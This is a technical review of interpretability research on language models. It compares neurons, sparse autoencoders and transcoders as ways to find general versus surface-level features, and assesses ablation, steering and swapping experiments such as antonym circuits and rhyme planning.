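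The essay attributes many of the remaining mixed neurons to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron responds to both a spelling and a meaning, so it is hard to classify as surface or abstract.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These figures depend on how much weak activity counts and how broadly "one job" is defined, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

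*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the company, gives more systematic evidence. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which neurons drove each neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

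Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, and like the detection tests for SAE features, it can fail to catch descriptions that are too broad. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that their method could have repaired. The descriptions capture much of what strong activations do, but the researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

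A small share of active neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A computation that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons is not easy to follow, even if each neuron is readable.

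The residual stream may need a dictionary even if neurons are readable. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. GPT-2 Small's dimensions support the expectation about the residual stream: it has 36,864 MLP neurons, which all write to a stream with 768 dimensions, so most of their vectors must overlap. Nearly all the SAEs that researchers have used to compare layers describe that stream.

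Neurons have one clear advantage for questions about depth because each belongs to a definite layer and shows what that layer adds. But they may substitute for dictionaries better in later layers than in early ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for transcoder features that closely match a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, such features account for almost none of the transcoder's activity in early layers but more than half from the middle of the model onward.

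Neurons also miss many narrow features. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. In a newer mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. A survey of neurons alone could therefore undercount features for specific phrases and make a model's layers look more abstract than they are.

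## Training methods that favour higher-level features

Many SAE features respond only to particular words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a Gemma 2 2B feature labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". They suggest that language models represent themes and situations, but that SAE training tends to miss them. They think this is more likely than the alternative explanation, that models represent little beyond what they need to predict the next word.

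If changing the training method produces more high-level features from the same model and layer, the information must have been in the layer already. Wang and colleagues made this comparison by training an SAE on the average vector of each passage. The share of features that passed their test for high-level meaning rose from 17.2% to 34.8%.

SAEs learn many local features partly because of what the model itself encodes. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, point out that much of a token's vector has to encode the token's place in the text and what comes next. An SAE needs many local features to reconstruct such vectors accurately, so their presence isn't necessarily a fault. It is a bigger problem when the dictionary lacks a general feature that the model represents.

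### How a general feature goes silent

Suppose a layer represents "Henry" as (1, 0) and "Robert" as (1, 1). The first number stands for male first names in general, and the second for Robert in particular. Both of these dictionaries rebuild the two vectors perfectly:

| | Accurate dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of "male first names" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of "Robert" | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
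| Active on "Henry" | Male first names, at 1 | Male first names, at 1 |
| Active on "Robert" | Both features, at 1 each | Only "Robert", at 1.41 |
| Total activation on "Robert" | 2 | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower sparsity penalty, and in a TopK SAE it also frees one active feature for use elsewhere. Its encoder only has to give the general feature a negative weight on the second number, which switches that feature off for "Robert". The general feature then detects male first names except Robert, a fault called absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in a feature that detects every female name except Lily.

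In feature splitting, several narrow features replace the general one altogether, as happened to the San Francisco feature in the larger Claude dictionaries. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both splitting and absorption in the GemmaScope SAEs, using features for the first letter of a word. To detect splitting, the researchers trained a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then added a second feature. If the classifier improved greatly, as it did for L but not for N, they counted the letter's feature as split. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Differences in sparsity as well as dictionary size could therefore make two layers seem to differ in abstraction.

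Trained SAEs don't always reach the solution that the penalty favours. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) made artificial data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some of them fired only when a parent feature did. None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, but none merged two of them into one direction. The SAEs rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but their directions were mostly far from the true ones and they had 10 to 28 times too many features active. Plascencia used the oldest type of SAE, so newer types may behave differently.

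### Nested groups and trees

One way to protect general features is to make a small group of features rebuild the input without help from the rest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with nested dictionaries, which it names after Russian dolls. The smallest contains only the first few features, the next contains those and more, and the largest contains them all. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of every size:

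loss = Σ ‖x − x̂(first m features)‖²

In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only "male first names". On "Robert", the accurate version rebuilds (1, 0), with a squared error of 1, while the absorbing version rebuilds nothing, with a squared error of 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so absorption now increases the total error.

However, features enter the small group because they often reduce the error, and common features aren't always abstract. Bhalla and colleagues list more than 50 features for the word "the" in one public Matryoshka SAE. They also trained their own and found that its first group contained most of the information about parts of speech. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that these SAEs do well on benchmarks but may not learn the same general features in every training run.

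Matryoshka SAEs also don't record which narrow feature belongs under which general one. Researchers usually look for pairs in which the narrow feature fires only when the general one does, but Cao and colleagues show that this test can pair unrelated features. One of their features fires on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for those words would count as belonging under it. Another has no clear meaning but fires on 20% of tokens, so it would count as the general feature for many others.

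Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns each child feature to a parent during training and lets the child fire only when that parent is active. The features are arranged in two or four levels, and as in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must rebuild the input without the lower ones. This pushes the directions of both parent and child towards the child's concept. Training periodically moves children that never fire to parents with more unexplained error.

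The Tree SAE was tested on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 features. A pair counted as true only if both the parent and the child were among the five features whose directions best matched a classifier trained to detect the child's concept. The Tree SAE had substantially more true pairs than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs, and about as little absorption as the Matryoshka SAE. But it had more features that never fired, and some of its pairs failed the test. In principle, the gate prevents absorption only by a feature's own children. If training put "Robert" under some other parent, "male first names" could still fail to fire on that name.

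### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Bhalla and colleagues instead use the order of the text. The sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy" is about plant biology throughout, but only the word "plants" is a plural noun. They therefore expect high-level features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens.

They reserve the first 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and the other 80% for low-level ones. The loss has three parts:

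loss = ‖x − x̂(high-level)‖² + ‖x − x̂(all)‖² + α × contrastive loss

The two reconstruction terms are those of a Matryoshka SAE with two groups, and α is set to 1. For the contrastive loss, each training batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens, mostly from different texts. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations on the later token of pair i and those on the earlier token of pair j. The loss for pair i is

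−log [exp s(i, i) / Σ exp s(i, j)]

where the sum runs over every pair j in the batch. A second term swaps the roles of the earlier and later tokens. With two pairs, if a token's similarity is 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other pair's token, the loss is 0.37. If the high-level features had the same activations everywhere, every similarity would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The features therefore have to be stable within a text and also differ between texts.

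The researchers trained these SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. They compared the SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 20/80 split.

To see what the features contained, Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations for questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. The classifiers predicted the subject of the question (topic), which question a token came from (context), and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than both alternatives on topic and context and about as well on part of speech. The researchers then varied the method in Pythia. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for classifiers that used five features.

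| Change to the method | Topic | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty on changes between tokens, instead of the contrastive loss | −7 | −10 | +1 |
| Random earlier token instead of the adjacent one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Half the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| A tenth of the features high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Comparing each token with a more distant one made the features much better at identifying the question but slightly worse at identifying its subject.

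Temporal SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the other two types. In Pythia they explained 94% of the variance, against 95% for Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. In Gemma they explained 75%, the same as Matryoshka SAEs and one point less than BatchTopK. Their interpretation scores were slightly lower than the others' in Pythia and equal in Gemma. Absorption was about the same as in Matryoshka SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues say that temporal SAEs had fewer split features, but the averages they report are slightly higher for temporal SAEs (2.19, against 1.96).

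The two groups only partly separate meaning from grammar. The high-level features captured topic and context much better, but both groups held equal amounts of information about parts of speech. Feature 2322 in the Gemma dictionary would fall in the high-level fifth, but its label is "words related to Colorado or colon", so it probably responds to the letters "Colo".

### Does slow change mean high-level?

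The evidence for temporal training is partly circular. The contrastive loss rewards activations that distinguish one text from another, and the context test measures almost the same ability, so success on that test is weak evidence that the features capture meaning. A feature can also be stable without representing a theme, for example if it detects French text or computer code. And some high-level events are brief, such as a writer giving up on one approach. Der and colleagues observe that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions rather than smoothly along the text.

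Bhalla and colleagues justify the assumption with earlier work in linguistics, which found that meaning persists over long stretches of text while grammar depends mostly on nearby words. They also stress that questions on the same subject ended up with similar high-level activations, even though training used no topic labels. The second argument is better because the contrastive loss alone doesn't explain this similarity. The loss treats two biology questions in the same batch as different texts and pushes their activations apart.

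Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object that choosing the high-level features in advance introduces "experimenter bias". They first looked for persistence in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which have no temporal training and so no loss that rewards persistence. Even in these SAEs, later vectors continued to point partly in a feature's direction after it fired. This effect faded faster when they joined sentences from unrelated documents, so some of it comes from the continuity of the document.

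Their own method gives each feature a running state and learns how slowly that state fades:

state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × activation now

With λ = 0.9, about 35% of a state remains after ten tokens, and with λ = 0.5, about 0.1%. The SAE learns a separate λ for each feature from reconstruction alone. Most features were fast, and a few were slow. A classifier using the slowest features identified the current exam subject nearly as well as one using features that the researchers had chosen with the subject labels.

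This supports the link between slow change and topic, although a slow state averages over many tokens, which would make the topic easier to detect anyway. The slow features were also harder to describe. In Gemma, their labels scored 0.79, against 0.89 for fast features, and slow features were more likely to fire on punctuation and conjunctions.

Luo and colleagues also retrained temporal SAEs on the same two layers, with mixed results. The scores below measure how abruptly activations change, so a lower score means smoother activations.

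| | Original: high-level | Original: low-level | Retrained: high-level | Retrained: low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The Gemma result held up, but in Pythia the high-level group was less smooth than the other group, so the benefit may depend on details of training.

An independent test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the stable features of temporal SAEs help identify what a document is about, but help much less with identifying what happens in it. The researchers used an SAE's activations to match one passage to another from the same document that shared few of its words. With a temporal SAE, the right passage was in the top five 64.1% of the time, the best result for any SAE trained on single tokens. But the temporal SAE was no better than an ordinary one at detecting backtracking without cue words.

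Training on whole passages doesn't require neighbouring tokens to agree. In the same retrieval test, an SAE that predicted the average vector of the next or previous passage scored 77.0%. Der and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B on an existing collection of chatbot conversations and averaged its vectors over each turn. In one turn, the chatbot had wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's features were about digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues chose this example because it showed the contrast between the two SAEs. A drawback of training only on averages is that the SAE can't rebuild the vectors of individual tokens.

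Other researchers have already used temporal SAEs. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked their features as Qwen maths models were trained with rewards for correct answers. It reports that easy problems strengthened features for direct answers and basic calculation, while medium problems also strengthened features for multi-step reasoning. Given the backtracking result, these feature labels need to be tested on reworded text. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the contrastive loss to video and found that the loss competes with reconstruction for the few active features.

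### Atomic features and larger dictionaries

Special training might be unnecessary if sufficiently large ordinary SAEs recover general features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue for this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that a model builds each vector from a few members of a fixed set of "atomic" features. Under this assumption, they prove that a larger dictionary recovers more of these features, starting with the most common, provided that the number of active features is right. They call this the "recovery principle".

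More exactly, a dictionary of size m recovers an atom if

p ≥ C × T(m)

Here p is how often the atom occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

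The theory also predicts that splitting is temporary. For example, a dictionary with room for only one feature about pets would learn a general pet feature. With room for two, it would learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general feature would disappear. With room for three, it could learn "pet", "dog" and "cat".

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They looked for features that detect an input's first letter or first two letters. The table shows how often the best feature for "a" fired on inputs with four different openings.

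| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature disappears and then returns, as predicted, and the largest dictionary also has separate features for all four pairs. But the number of active features also increased, from 32 in the two smaller dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the dip went away. They conclude that too few active features may be the main cause of splitting. Absorption may also have worsened with size in GemmaScope because the wider SAEs had too few active features.

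Other results also fit the theory. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components, an older way of finding directions. For opening letters, cities and biological species, detection was best at every level of the hierarchy in the two largest dictionaries.

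The largest dictionary for Google's Gemini embedding model contained 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Peng and colleagues identified these pairs by how features fire together, so some could be false pairs of the kind Cao and colleagues describe.

These results may not carry over to the layers of a language model. An embedding model has to summarise a whole text in one vector, so its SAE needs fewer features about the current or next token. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as the natural next test. Researchers could train large dictionaries at several depths, vary the number of active features, and see whether the general features missing from early layers appear.

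## What happens when features are removed or amplified

A feature can fire on a concept even if the model doesn't use that feature. For example, a "Robert" feature could be active at layer 20 even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers change its activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

A strong activation doesn't guarantee a strong effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, estimate the effect of deleting a feature from the model's gradient. At a single position, the output changes by roughly

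change ≈ −z × (d · g)

Here z is the feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and g is how much the output would change if the vector moved slightly in each direction. Suppose one feature has an activation of 4 and a d · g of 0.01, while another has an activation of 1 and a d · g of 0.2. Deleting them changes the output by −0.04 and −0.2, so deleting the weaker feature has five times the effect. We can learn about z by collecting texts that activate a feature, but we generally can't learn about g this way.

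In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Deleting the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed this, but deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but they also tested single-feature deletions more broadly. When a deletion had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a prediction based on activations.

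### Ablation, steering and swapping

Researchers mainly use three interventions, and a clear result means something different for each.

| Intervention | New vector | What a clear effect shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − z·d | The model relies on the feature for this output | Other features may supply the same information |
| Steering | x + c·d | The direction can produce the effect | The strength c may be far outside the natural range |
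| Swapping | x − z·d + z′·d′ | Later layers can use one feature in place of the other | The replacement may also need an unnatural strength |

If ablating a feature has no effect, that is weak evidence that the feature is unimportant. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, points out that a model can read the same information from several tokens. If researchers remove it at one position, the model may recover it from another.

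Swapping one group of features for another is often the most informative test because researchers can predict the particular new answer it should produce. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". When they suppressed a group of Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". Damage to the model could cause a wrong answer, but it is unlikely to make the model name California's capital.

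### Deleting features for single words

Features that respond to one word are the surface end of the scale, and their expected effect is easy to state. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied 3.9 million features from six models. They looked at the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly and calculated two measures:

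gap = (highest activation − second highest) / highest activation

purity = share of the 20 tokens that are forms of the same word

A single-token feature must have a gap of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6, and its token must be a complete word. For example, if a "Robert" feature's two highest activations are 10 and 6, and 14 of its 20 tokens are "Robert", its gap is 0.4 and its purity is 0.7.

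In GPT-2 Small, 364 of about 295,000 features passed, and 331 of those (91%) were in layer 0. This is partly because the layer-0 dictionary describes token vectors before any attention, so its features can't depend on other words. These counts include only complete words, and without that requirement 4,227 features would have passed.

In Gemma 2 2B, no layer has more than 6% of the single-token features. But Cho and colleagues counted these features differently, by comparing decoder directions with the model's token vectors and keeping at most about 1% of each layer's features. That rule would spread the features fairly evenly over the layers of any model, so the difference from GPT-2 isn't good evidence that the models themselves differ.

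There is better evidence of a sharp change after layer 0. In GPT-2 Small, 87% of layer-0 features had no close match in layer 1 (a feature direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3). From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16% lacked one. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 83% and 52%, and they fell below 5% in later layers. We would expect this if attention adds a lot of context at the start and later layers make smaller changes.

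For the ablations, the researchers selected features in every model by decoder direction. They deleted each feature wherever it fired and measured the change in the logit of that feature's word, which is the model's score for the word as the next token. They compared this with the effect of deleting other features of similar strength. Across seven combinations of model and SAE family, deleting single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers.

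| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose word kept a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

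The last column is based on a next-word prediction taken directly from the layer where the deletion took place. A word kept a similar rank if its position in the list of likely next words no more than doubled.

The effects are reliable but often tiny. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the median fall in the word's logit was 0.0024, which lowers its odds by about 0.2%. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.37, or about 31%. The test is also odd, because it deletes the "Robert" feature on the word "Robert" and measures whether the model becomes less likely to write "Robert" again immediately afterwards. A model could use the name in many ways that this would miss.

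The selection method may also account for some of the effect. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to represent input words and to predict output words, so removing a direction that resembles a word's vector tends to lower that word's score. To check this, Cho and colleagues used as controls other features whose directions were as similar to the word's vector as they could find. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers, but the controls' directions were often much less similar to the word's vector than theirs were.

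### Early and late deletions

In Gemma 2 2B, deleting features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as deleting features in the first quarter. Early deletions instead changed what later layers represented. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features affect the output through later layers, while late features affect it directly.

The evidence for a direct effect of late features is convincing in Gemma, and it shows that features for single words still matter near the output. The evidence about early features is weaker. The researchers added up the disruption over all later layers and found it was 4 to 16 times as large for early deletions. But in a 26-layer model, the first quarter has about nine times as many layers after it as the last quarter, which could explain much of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B also doesn't fit the pattern, since its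 largest drop, 1.83, came from deletions at layer 1 and the effect was much smaller near the end.

The choice of SAE changes the results even within one model. Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK features for the same word in the same layer of Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 3 1B. The BatchTopK features disrupted later layers nearly twice as much as the GemmaScope features. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the score by 0.38 with GemmaScope and 2.72 with BatchTopK. Results from the two families were mostly similar for code and maths terms but often differed for function words.

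The type of activation function doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers compared SAEs of equal size on one layer, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features, the opposite of what the family comparison suggested. Sparsity did matter for TopK SAEs. As the number of active features rose from 25 to 100, the average drop in the score shrank from 0.152 to 0.036, presumably because each feature contributed less.

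Cho and colleagues also describe LlamaScope features as redundant, because deleting one rarely changed its word's rank much. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama models, so this difference might come from the models rather than from LlamaScope. The redundancy claim also doesn't fit well with the large drops in Llama's final scores.

### Opposites in three languages

The best evidence for an abstract feature whose effect matches its meaning comes from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace which features led to each answer, then tested the result by changing features in the model itself.

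Researchers divided the task of giving the opposite of "small" into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language, and swapped the features for each one separately.

| Part changed | Where the features were | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the end of the prompt | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" |
| Operand | Early layers, on the word "small" | Features for heat | An opposite of "hot" |
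| Language | First few layers, at the end of the prompt | Features for another language | The same answer in that language |

The replacement features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, but the model still answered in the language of the prompt it was given. A feature that only promoted the English word "little" could not have done this. The operation therefore seems partly separate from both the word and the language, which is close to what people usually mean by an abstract relation.

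In the swap, the answer changed only once the synonym features were about four times as active as in the English synonym prompt, and the researchers made them six times as active. The antonym features help to produce "large" by changing attention patterns. The method can't trace this important step because the transcoder replaces only the MLPs.

In this example, the relation appears in the middle layers, after the features for the word and the language. The exact layers are uncertain because a cross-layer transcoder tends to place features in the earliest layer where it can detect them. Lindsey and colleagues found support for the general picture in a broader test. They recorded which features fired on both a paragraph and its translation, and compared this overlap with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language,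 while those in the middle were more often shared across languages.

Even the shared features favour English. Those for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They also found very similar features across languages, with separate features for producing each language.

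These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The antonym circuit shows that a model can represent a relation this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Features that recognise and carry out a task

Researchers have also used SAEs to find relation features in an open model. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model, prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the model has to infer the task from the examples.

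Earlier work had found that the average vector on the arrows, called a task vector, can make a model do the task without any examples. To find out which features it contains, Kharlapenko and colleagues started with the SAE's own description of the vector, which included many irrelevant features. They then adjusted the feature weights θ to minimise

loss = prediction error on the task + λ‖θ‖₁

The second term pushes weights towards zero, so only features that help with the task tend to remain. This removed about 70% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect.

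Some of the remaining features fire just before the model completes a task. In ordinary text, the antonym feature fires on "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold", before the second antonym appears. Such a feature could have low token entropy because it often fires on the same word, which would be misleading because the feature represents a relation.

Most of these execution features improved only one task when the researchers amplified them. The exceptions were mainly features shared by related tasks, such as translations, which needed another feature to specify the language. This resembles how Claude 3.5 Haiku separates the operation from the language, although Gemma 1 2B is a much smaller model.

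A second group, called task-detection features, fires on the answers in the examples. Their effect was strongest at layer 11, just before the execution features at layer 12. When Kharlapenko and colleagues deleted detection features, the matching execution features became much less active for most tasks. The link was weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into their "-ing" forms.

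Some detection features may be fairly shallow. One fires on "-ing" forms, so it could recognise the ending without representing the change from "run" to "running". The execution features are better evidence because they fire before the answer. But the researchers selected them because they improve the task, so it isn't surprising that amplifying them helps. It is more informative that most of them help only one task.

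Task vectors worked best in the middle layers, which supports a link between relations and depth. The search for the wider circuit is less useful for testing this link because it covered only layers 10 to 17. Kharlapenko and colleagues left out earlier layers partly because they expected those layers to handle individual tokens. Even in the layers they searched, recovering 60% of the model's performance on the tasks took about 500 features, counted separately for each type of token.

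### Relations compared with facts and topics

The causal evidence is more limited for relations than for topics and facts. It comes from fewer models and a small number of simple tasks. Relation features are also harder to test because they have no fixed set of words to promote. A feature for France should make French places and words more likely in many contexts, while an antonym feature should promote "large" after "small" and "cold" after "hot".

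In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this difference at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They deleted the same feature in many contexts and compared how the scores of possible next tokens changed. They studied stored knowledge using features that help the model name a city's country, and operations using tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule about invented words.

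Deleting a fact feature more often produced related changes across contexts, though these usually varied in several ways. Deleting an operation feature mostly produced scattered changes, which Hoang and colleagues argue is consistent with the feature's role, since the word to copy is different each time. The scatter also makes it hard to distinguish a working operation feature from one with unpredictable side effects by output words alone.

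The researchers found 5 to 78 operation features per task in the standard ReLU SAE, compared with 12,900 fact features, so there are far fewer features to work with when studying relations. The gap doesn't mean that fact features are that much more common in the SAE, because the researchers selected the two groups by different methods.

The best available test is to swap features and check whether the model produces the correct new answer. By that standard, the antonym experiment is at least as good as most evidence for topic features, but few experiments like it exist.

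### Planned rhymes

A plan for a later word would be another kind of abstract information, since the word hasn't appeared yet. Lindsey and colleagues reported such planning when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. At the line break before a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Changing these features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

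In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six cross-layer transcoders. Steering again worked at only one position, but this time it was the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

Jacopin then stopped the prompt at the line break, so the models had to write the whole line. With the smaller of two transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, steering towards "around" made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines. Steering didn't make the line more likely to end in the intended rhyme once Jacopin excluded lines containing the inserted word. The features seem to have promoted their word as the next one to be written, whatever its place in the line.

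Jacopin might have tested the wrong features. They were chosen because their decoder directions promoted rhyming words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from the finished rhyme. Jacopin also ran a test in Gemma 2 2B that didn't depend on features. It replaced the entire vector at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem that differed only in the rhyming word just before the break. The new line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference could easily be chance, and the test was sensitive enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

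This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't plan these rhymes at the line break, but it is weak evidence about larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that planning increased with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For example, a feature for the upcoming word "accountant" could make a model write "an" instead of "a". Even the larger models seldom planned rhymes far ahead.

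Two other studies suggest that the result depends on the model family as well as model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict the rhyme from a model's activations. In Gemma 3, classifiers that read the line break outperformed those that read the next position by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, this advantage was clear only in the largest models. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". The feature also fires at the line break, where the model could plan a rhyme, and amplifying it produces that rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to the line break in this way.

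### Promoting words and representing concepts

A feature's weights partly show how it affects the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* multiplies each feature's decoder direction by the model's output vectors to find the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. It calls a feature "semantic" if those tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. "Word-like" would be a better name, since one typical list contains "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

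In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features pass this test on average. The share is high in early layers, falls in the middle and rises again near the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rises steadily with depth, to more than half in the last layer. The deletion results support the classification. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a word-like feature changed the score of its main token more than removing a similar-sized feature did.

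The same study multiplies decoder directions by the weights of the next attention layer to show how a feature at one position changes which positions it attends to and how strongly other positions attend to it. These interactions are largest in the middle layers. Deleting features with a specialised role in attention changed the relevant attention far more than deleting matched features did.

Middle-layer features in Gemma therefore less often promote a coherent group of words, and may act more through attention. This doesn't make them abstract, but a search for promoted words would miss some abstract features. For instance, the antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku act partly by changing attention.

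A model can also represent a concept without mentioning it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives the example of a neutral report that quotes abusive language. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers deleted features that contributed to a classifier's toxicity score but not to the next word. The score fell from 103 to 41, and the next word never changed. Deleting features that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and barely affected the score. Some separation was inevitable because the researchers chose each group for its influence on one result and not the other, but the size of the effects still shows that a model's output alone can be a poor test of what it represents.

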